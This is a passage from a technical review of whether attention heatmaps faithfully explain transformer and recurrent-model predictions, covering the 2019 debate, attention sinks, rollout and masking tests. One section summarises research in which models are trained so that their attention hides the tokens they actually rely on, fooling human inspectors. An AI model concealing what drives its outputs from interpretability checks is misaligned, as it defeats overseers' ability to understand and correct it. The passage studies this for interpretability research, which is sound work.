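Jain and Wallace's main critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), found this part of the paper convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Others have questioned judging attention by its agreement with other explanation methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods tend to disagree with each other in general, and the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that judging explanations by their consistency causes problems for many approaches besides attention. Jain and Wallace themselves do not treat gradients as the ground truth. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by them could simply use the gradients.

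### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second experiment changed only the attention weights of a trained model. In one film review, the BiLSTM gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive verdict at 0.01. They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and produced the same probability. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

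They repeated the shuffling 100 times for every test text and took the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one token had held a large share of the attention. They also searched for the most different weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that would leave the prediction almost where it was. In its simplest form, the search is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \leq \epsilon$$

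JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that fall on entirely different tokens. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the output probabilities. With two classes, it equals the change in either class's probability. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the prediction could change by at most one percentage point. For many texts, the search still found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69.

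For example, suppose a text has three positions whose hidden states, taken alone, would give logits of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Whatever the attention weights are, the weighted sum gives a logit between −4.7 and −4.5, so the probability stays between 0.009 and 0.011. Two heatmaps of this text could differ as much as possible and the answer would be the same. A large difference between a clean and an attacked heatmap is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the difference affected the answer.

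The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction substantially, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace think this is because the presence of a few words is nearly enough to establish that a patient is diabetic.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the altered weights did not come from any model. Training fits the attention layer and the rest of the network to each other, but Jain and Wallace bypassed the attention layer and searched for new weights separately for each text. They could adjust 179 weights and had to hold only one number steady, so they were almost bound to succeed. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that nobody would have relied on these weights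 as an explanation, because the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace accept that the attention layer may be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

The objection is fair against the claim that the two heatmaps are equally good explanations. It is weaker against the narrower claim that, for many texts, where the attention went hardly affected the output, given the hidden states.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

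Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on BiLSTMs with the same six datasets. The simplest was to retrain the model with every attention weight frozen at the same value. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Because the model did nearly as well without learned attention, they considered these two datasets unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions, and dropped them. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups.

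Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention varies from that alone. On SST, the attention maps were similar across models. On texts about patients without diabetes, the maps varied widely, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different alternative maps for those texts. Control edits provide the same kind of baseline for comparing clean and attacked maps.

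In the third test, they took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them as fixed weights in a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model.

The fourth test answered their own objection to Jain and Wallace. They trained a complete new model, the adversary, to imitate the original model's predictions with attention as different as possible. Its training minimised

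$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, and KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on moving the attention. They also froze the adversary's weights into the simple network. These are the F1 scores:

| Model and its attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
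|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

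On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. The gain was small on three of them, but it counts against the idea that attention is arbitrary. The network did much worse with the adversary's weights on every dataset except Anemia, where the adversary's attention had stayed closer to the original.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's results with adversarially trained models partly support Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a model whose F1 score was about as good as the original's but whose attention differed from it by an average JSD of more than 0.4. They accept that attention is easy to manipulate this way, but consider the effect much smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

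The IMDB results limit what the simple-network test can establish. The adversary whose weights lowered the simple network's score to 0.700 scored 0.905 itself, as good as the original model, with attention at a distance of 0.615 from the original's. The test measures whether attention carries information about which words matter to the task, not whether the model that produced the weights used those words. A heatmap from before or after an attack is meant to show whether the model used them.

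### Erasing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention identifies which of the hidden states entering the attention layer are important. This was a weaker requirement than Jain and Wallace's, since they did not test whether attention identifies the important words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest so that they again added up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

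The models predicted topics for Yahoo Answers questions and star ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes. Some models had attention over words, and others, called hierarchical attention networks, had a final attention layer over sentences. Both groups included models with a recurrent network before the attention layer, models with a convolutional network that mixed only neighbouring words or sentences, and models with neither.

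In the recurrent hierarchical models, erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision in about 9% of the Yahoo texts, 14% of the IMDB texts and 10% of the Amazon and Yelp texts. Erasing a random sentence changed it less often. Erasing the top-weighted sentence usually had a larger effect than erasing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But even where the top weight exceeded the random sentence's weight by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

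An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the erased sentence was unimportant. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith's other test is less affected by this problem because it compares several rankings on the same text. They erased hidden states from the top of each ranking downwards until the decision changed, which takes few erasures if the ranking is good. They ranked the states by attention, by the gradient with respect to each attention weight, by the product of the two, and at random.

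Ranking by attention beat the random order but often needed many more erasures than ranking by the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional part, the gradient found a smaller set to erase for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it did so at least 1.6 times as often as attention. The product of attention and the gradient was often slightly better still, which favours gradient-weighted attention. In the models without any mixing before the attention layer, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which matches Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging model.

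In 2020, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten raised a philosophical objection to experiments like this. They argued, as Bastings and Filippova report, that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays fixed, which nobody can do to the attention in a deep network. On that view, attention fails as a causal explanation by definition. This seems too strict for practical purposes, since it would also rule out most other experiments on the inside of a network.

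### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi and colleagues avoided the complaint about detached weights by training models that produced misleading attention themselves. They chose a list of words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

The sum is the total attention on the listed words $I$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is about 2.3 when those words receive 90% of the attention and about 0.1 when they receive 10%. For models with several heads, the penalty was either averaged over the heads or applied only to the head with the most attention on those words.

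They designed the tasks so that a model needs the listed words for high accuracy. In the gender task, each biography's label came from its pronouns alone. In the sentiment task, they added an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and listed all the words of the review. They tested a BiLSTM, a simpler model with attention directly on word embeddings, and BERT, the only transformer tested in the four papers. The results below are for BERT with the averaged penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$. The attention figures are the share of the classification token's attention that fell on the listed words.

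| Task | Accuracy without the listed words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention | With the penalty: accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment with an added sentence | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |
| Admission from reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7%, 2.6% | 76.2%, under 0.1% |

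The gender and sentiment tasks give the clearest evidence. A model could not reach 99.9% accuracy while ignoring the pronouns, yet the attention map of a model that did reach it would show almost no weight on them. Pruthi and colleagues had also blocked attention between the listed words and the other words, so information from the listed words could not reach the classification token through another word. The smaller models sometimes lost accuracy, as when the BiLSTM fell from 76.9% to about 61% on the sentiment task.

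They traced where the information went in the two simpler models. When they set the BiLSTM's attention on pronouns to zero after training, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent layer had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. The embedding model has no recurrent layer, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Its pronoun vectors had grown longer during training, which offset their small attention weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector a hundred times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original.

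Three graduate students also viewed heatmaps from BiLSTMs for the occupation task, with 50 examples for each kind of attention. All the models used gender, but the students thought it had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three people is a very small sample, although they agreed almost perfectly.

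The experiment shows that low attention does not always mean low influence, in BERT as well as in recurrent models, so a drop in a word's attention is not enough to conclude that an attacked model "no longer used" it. The experiment does not establish that ordinary attention maps are misleading, because these models were trained with a special objective.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

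*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the literature that followed. Of the 22 studies whose architecture it names, only nine include a transformer, and only one used a GPT model (GPT-2). The specific correlations and counts of changed decisions reported in 2019 therefore do not carry over to today's language models. Serrano and Smith also warned that attention with several heads might behave differently.

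Pruthi and colleagues' translation experiments are evidence against the idea that attention is a better guide to a model's predictions when the model depends on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights showed that a BiLSTM hardly needs attention to classify text. Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent English-to-German model did need it. The model scored 24.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, but only 18.5 with equal weights. Yet when they trained it to put less attention on the corresponding English words, reducing their share from 20.6% to 7.0%, it still scored 23.7. Reducing the share to 1.1% lowered the score further, to 20.6.

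A transformer depends on attention even more, but each of its layers repeats the mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed for the poor correlations. Their averaging model, where attention did agree with the gradients, resembles at most a transformer's first layer.

### What the two sides meant by "explanation"

"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation", the two best-known papers, disagree less than their titles suggest. In the first, Jain and Wallace asked whether attention shows why a model made its prediction. They required an explanation to be exclusive, so if one heatmap highlights "waste", another highlights "was", and both give the same prediction, the heatmaps cannot both be right. In the second, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that people offer attention as "an explanation; not the explanation".

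Suppose a review calls a film "dull and lifeless", and either adjective alone would be enough for a negative prediction. A heatmap that marks only "dull" shows a sufficient reason for the prediction, but not the only one. Jain and Wallace considered this case and would want the heatmap to mark both words, but they acknowledge that others may accept just one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that some researchers use "explanation" for any plausible account of a decision, faithful or not. Under that definition, a second account does not count against the first, and only people can judge the result. They consider Jain and Wallace's requirement reasonable under the stricter definition, where high attention on a word has to mean that the word led the model to its prediction. They end by cautioning anyone who expects attention to provide one true, faithful account.

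The requirement for an attack figure falls between the two. The map need not be the only possible explanation, but it has to identify the words that influenced this particular output, and showing which words usually matter is not enough.

Bastings and Filippova found that most papers in the debate had this goal, often without stating it, and that the intended reader was usually a developer who wants to know what the model does. For this purpose, they see no good argument for using attention. Methods that trace the output back to the input, such as gradient methods, take the whole computation into account, while attention weights describe one point in it, after information from different words has already mixed. The gradient is also easy to compute, requiring one line of code and one backward pass. They do not claim that the alternatives are always reliable, and they call any list of token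 scores an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

Attention can still serve other goals. Bibal and colleagues separate local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. Studies of BERT found attention heads that link verbs to their objects or pronouns to the nouns they stand for. These global findings describe what the model has learned, but they don't explain why it called a given review positive. Heatmaps from before and after an attack are meant to explain individual predictions, so they are local explanations.

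### Positions since 2024

No experiment or proof has settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which approaches the question mathematically, notes that Jain and Wallace, like their critics, relied mainly on experiments.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, make the most direct case for attention as an explanation in transformers. They hold that the formal arguments against it are incorrect. Their method starts from the fact that part of an attention pattern may have no effect. If three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), then the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the sum (0.5, 0.5), and so do the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Naim and Asher isolate the part that has an effect and call it efficient attention. They report, with experiments on four datasets, that it provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions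 for predicting the output in tasks that require context. Their claim covers only this processed attention, in tasks and models where attention plays an explanatory role, so it doesn't support using a map of raw weights as an explanation.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores a token in a decoder model by how consistently it receives the maximal attention across layers. Lan, Xu and colleagues report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex techniques, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay. Their argument is mostly about efficiency, and their faithfulness result is limited by the weaknesses of the faithfulness tests, on which random scores did so well in Huang and Chan's comparison.

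Other researchers use attention as a signal for tasks such as detecting hallucinations, and this can work even if the weights don't reveal why the model answered as it did. *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses attention to split a question into a part that receives much of it and a part that receives little. It then uses the consistency of the model's answers to each part to estimate whether the original answer is a hallucination.

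*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) measures attention to the constraints in a prompt. It takes the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention, and divides the share of constraint tokens in that set by their share in the whole context. If constraint tokens are 10% of the context but 30% of the set, the score is 3. Unlike a raw sum of attention, this controls for the length of the constraints. The score describes where the attention went, and a model can break a constraint even when the score is high.

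In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) regard raw attention weights as insufficient evidence of causal importance, partly because of experiments that remove whole heads. In 2019, Michel and colleagues switched off BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. The same year, Voita and colleagues found that heads with high weights on adjacent tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words were essential despite lower average attention. Much of the colour in a map averaged over all heads may therefore come from heads that could be removed with little effect.

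Kadem and Zheng would keep attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which a researcher then has to test by changing the attention heads and measuring the effect on the output. By that standard, the fall in attention on the cell with 62,202 spectators points to a connection worth testing in Llama but does not show why the model failed.

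## Why attention and influence differ inside a transformer

The 2019 experiments found a gap between attention and influence, mostly in recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In a transformer, the gap has several causes, which later studies measured separately. Each cause limits what one can conclude when a word's attention differs between a clean and an attacked input.

### The size of the value vector

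As the pronoun vectors in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment showed, a vector's length can offset its attention weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the two together. Their norm-based analysis replaces the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, the length of the vector that token $j$ contributes to position $i$. Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. A token with an attention weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8, twice as much.

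Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In one head, the length of the vector $f(x)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The classification token, separators, commas and full stops received very high attention weights but generally contributed little because their vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely cancelled out, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while their attention weights hardly depended on frequency. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through vector length, which an attention map doesn't show.

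Correcting for the length of value vectors may matter less among ordinary tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that these lengths are nearly constant within a head, except for the first token's. Length also doesn't capture direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may have no effect on the target score. Gradient-weighted attention accounts for direction.

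An attack that swaps a word changes both the attention weight and the value vector at that position. Suppose a rare synonym replaces a common word, the weight falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and the vector's length rises from 2 to 4. The attention heatmap shows a third less attention on the word, but its contribution, measured as weight times length, has grown from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention while contributing little content. In BERT the separators behave this way. In decoder models the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to that marker, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

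In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. The table gives the percentage of such heads for three kinds of input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
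| Llama 2 7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

A string of random tokens has no meaning, so the sink cannot depend much on what the text says. When the input is one token repeated throughout, the Llama and Mistral models compute the same vector at every position, and attention spreads across all positions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated tokens draw about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of a normal sentence. An attack that adds a run of identical tokens could therefore shift a lot of attention for reasons unrelated to the words' meaning.

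Sinks arise partly because the softmax makes every position's weights add up to 1, even when no position holds information useful to the head. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a function that lacks this constraint, no sinks emerged. In Llama 3 8B, they found that the first token's key vector points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which attracts attention, while its value vector is much shorter than average. For GPT-2 Medium, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites a measurement that the start token's value vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

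*One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows why such attention has little effect. The length of a weighted sum cannot exceed the weighted sum of the lengths:

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big\| \;\le\; \sum_j a_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a vector of length 0.1 and 0.1 on a vector of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.19 and barely changes the residual stream.

For example, Barbero and colleagues found that one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, gives high attention to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head is effectively off when it attends to the marker, which serves as a sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role because every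 later position can access it, while it never receives information from them.

Barbero and colleagues think that attention sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens until they are hard to tell apart. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through the layers. Without the start marker, the change affected the other positions much more strongly, and the attention maps became smoother. Including a start marker can therefore change how far an adversarial word swap spreads.

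Other findings complicate this account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that sinks bias individual heads towards nearby tokens, and that training choices can suppress sinks without degrading language modelling. This is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, although a model can be good at language modelling overall without using long contexts well. Many explanations link sinks to the unusually large hidden vector of the first token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 in which that vector has an ordinary size, and suggests that some bias towards the first token may remain. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. If so, attention to the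 sink sometimes does influence what the model produces.

Deleting the sink from a map and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can hide a change in attention. In the first pair of rows below, the attention on both words halves, but the rescaled maps are identical.

| Input | Sink | "film" | "dull" | Rescaled "film", "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, first pair | 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.60, 0.40 |
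| Attacked, first pair | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Clean, second pair | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Attacked, second pair | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.40, 0.60 |

Rescaling has the opposite problem in the second pair, where it turns a difference of 0.004 into one of 0.20. The map then shows a large reversal in a head that is almost inactive. A comparison should therefore report the sink's share for each input alongside the rescaled maps. In the sports-table example, the fall in attention on the correct competition alone does not show how much of that attention moved to other cells and how much moved to a sink. Deleting the start marker from the input is not equivalent to deleting it from the map, because changing the input makes the model compute different attention weights.

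### Mixing across layers

An attention map labels its columns with words, but from the second layer onwards the heads read vectors that already combine several words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of each vector still came from the token at its own position. For the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ in some layer, the share of input token $i$ is

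$$c_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial e_j / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j / \partial x_k\|}$$

A token's share is the size of the gradient of $e_j$ with respect to the token's embedding $x_i$, divided by the sum of these sizes over all tokens. Across 408 examples in BERT, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token.

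However, a linear mapping from the last layer's vectors back to the embeddings identified the original token 93% of the time. The vector at the position of "film" can be recognisable as "film" even when it is mostly sensitive to other words, so recognising the token does not justify attributing everything the vector passes on to that token.

Attention rollout traces attention back to the words with the same kind of matrix product as Chefer and colleagues' method, but it uses attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention over its heads to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ and give it the same weight as the identity matrix $I$:

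$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "dull" and 0.2 to itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. In the second, the classification token gives 0.8 to "film", 0.2 to itself and none to "dull", so a map of that layer gives "dull" a score of zero. Rollout accounts for the residual stream by halving every attention weight and adding 0.5 to each token's weight on itself. This leaves 0.4 from the classification token to "film" and 0.4 from "film" to "dull", so "dull" gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. "Film" gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the classification token keeps 0.60.

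Attention rollout assumes that exactly half of the information stays in place in every layer, that all heads matter equally, and that information combines linearly in proportion to the weights. It leaves out the value vectors and the feedforward networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, like raw attention, it also ignores the target score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore defines "information flow" as what the rollout matrix encodes, not as exactly how the model's vectors change.

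Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Attention in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. But raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, reached 0.69. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared the maps with gradients for 100 film-review sentences, and the last layer's correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout's gain on the small model is therefore weak evidence for using it on larger ones.

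Attention sinks are a particular problem for rollout, which treats attention to a sink as transported information even though the sink's value vector may carry almost none. Suppose every position in a decoder gives 80% of its attention to the first token in every layer. With the residual stream included, 60% of each position's score goes to other tokens in each layer, so after 12 layers only $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2%, is left for them.

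Decoder maps also have a positional bias. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout would favour early tokens in a decoder, because more positions can attend to them, and recommend correcting for this. When *AtMan* (2023) applied an adapted version of rollout to a decoder that processes images and text, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches instead.

A late layer's attention to "film" may therefore differ between a clean and an attacked input because a different word changed. If the attack replaces "dull" with "slow", the vector at "film" changes too, and so can the attention it receives. A rollout map includes these indirect routes, but a shift in the map could have started in any layer and may reflect the method's fixed assumptions more than the model's computation.

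### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output need not determine its attention weights. For one position in a text of $N$ tokens, let $a$ be the row of $N$ weights and $T$ the table whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$. The head's output is $aT$. Because each head works with short value vectors, with $d_v$ entries, $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent rows. When the text is long enough, there are changes $\tilde{a}$ to the weights that satisfy

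$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad (a + \lambda\tilde{a})\,T = aT$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, and the second keeps the weights adding up to 1. The factor $\lambda$ only has to be small enough that no weight becomes negative. In the previous section's example, the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the change $\tilde{a}$ was (0.1, 0.1, −0.2).

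There are at least $N - d_v - 1$ independent changes of this kind. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 per head, and longer texts have more. This is a mathematical reason to expect in transformers what Jain and Wallace found by search in recurrent networks.

Brunner and colleagues project out the part of the attention weights that has no effect and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention agreed less as texts grew beyond 64 tokens. Effective attention lacked the high attention to separators in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. Because effective attention can contain negative weights and need not add up to 1, Naim and Asher designed their efficient attention to remain a probability distribution.

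*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof starts from the finished weights and leaves out how the model computes them. Once the queries, keys and softmax are included, the model may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights, depending on the size $d_k$ of the key vectors. Even so, the part of a weight pattern that $T$ cancels out still has no effect.

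A large attention shift can therefore lie partly or wholly in directions that do not affect the head's output. An attack also changes the value vectors, so the output can change even when the attention weights stay the same. Effective attention has to be computed for each input with that input's own $T$, since subtracting the raw maps first would mix changes in attention weights with changes in value vectors.

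### Supporting and opposing words

Attention weights are never negative. A word that lowers the target score can have the same weight as a word that raises it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a test. They take the token $x^*$ with the largest explanation score, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

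$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means the token supported the answer. If the map gives a token a positive score but removing it makes the model more confident, the map violates the test. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, setting its attention weights to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

Their transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images. The other models included recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer, most of them for text. The table gives the percentage of inputs that violated the test, so lower is better.

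| Explanation | Transformers | Other attention models |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8 | 42.5 |
| Raw attention | 45.4 | 30.9 |
| Attention × length of the value vector | 42.3 | 24.4 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4 | not applicable |
| Attention × gradient | 28.7 | 6.9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 21.2 | not applicable |

In the transformers, raw attention did barely better than random scores. Correcting for vector length or for mixing hardly helped, since neither adds a sign to the scores. Using gradients helped a great deal, but even the best method gave the wrong sign for about one input in five.

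The missing sign is only part of the problem. On Yelp reviews, Liu and colleagues cut violations from 31% to 16% by multiplying the attention weights by the gradient's sign alone, and to 15% by multiplying them by its size alone. Raw attention therefore also tends to pick the wrong token. The test is coarse because it examines only the top token and counts a tiny rise in confidence as much as a large one. The transformer results come from questions about images, so the exact percentages may not hold for text.

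Another study of images suggests that an increase in attention can be misleading. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, replaced objects in photographs with others that fitted the scene well or badly, such as a piece of ham in place of a laptop on a desk. They asked models to name the object and, in LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, divided the attention on the object by the attention on the rest of the image. Out-of-place objects attracted more attention than fitting ones, whether or not the model named them correctly. Yet across the six models tested, accuracy was about 0.4 for badly fitting objects and 0.8 for the original ones. Within each condition, correct answers generally went with more attention to the object, so the measure combined the effect of an unusual input with the effect of successful recognition.

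If an attack on a review increases the model's attention to "charming" and changes the label to negative, the extra attention does not show that "charming" caused the change. The word may have supported "positive" both before and after the attack, while other words outweighed it.

### Averaging over heads

Most attention maps average over heads, which can hide a head with a specialised function. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B switches between a sharp focus on one token and the start marker. If a similar head in a layer of 12 raised its weight on a word from 0.05 to 0.95 while the other heads stayed the same, the layer's average would rise by only 0.075. The average over all 144 heads of a BERT-sized model would rise by about 0.006. If one head moved 0.8 of its attention from "film" to "dull" and another did the reverse, the average would not change.

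Averaging also gives heads equal weight, even when their effects on the output differ greatly. *GMAR* (2025) addresses this for image transformers by using gradients to weight the heads before computing rollout. Abnar and Zuidema point out that rollout can also follow each head separately, but that requires accounting for how the feedforward network mixes the heads' outputs. They averaged the heads for simplicity.

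An attention map averaged across heads can shift only slightly even when one important head changes completely. Maps of individual heads don't hide such changes, but with 144 heads, a few will probably look strikingly different after almost any edit to the text.

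## Checking a heatmap against the model

A before-and-after figure depends on each of its two maps showing which tokens affected the output. Anyone with access to the model can test a single map by changing the text or the model and measuring what happens. If a map fails this test, comparing it with another is of little use.

### Masking tests

A masking test removes the tokens that a map ranks highest, or keeps only those tokens, and measures the change in the output. The standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-ranked tokens:

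$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability when the top tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better, despite the name.

Both results depend on how many tokens count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and take the average. This is the AOPC from the Grad-SAM tests, but with the loss measured in probability instead of accuracy:

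$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\Big(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\Big)$$

$B$ is the set of five cut-offs, and $k = 0$ is the unaltered text, where the loss is zero. Suppose a model assigns "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a 100-token review. The table shows how that probability might fall as tokens are removed.

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
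| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
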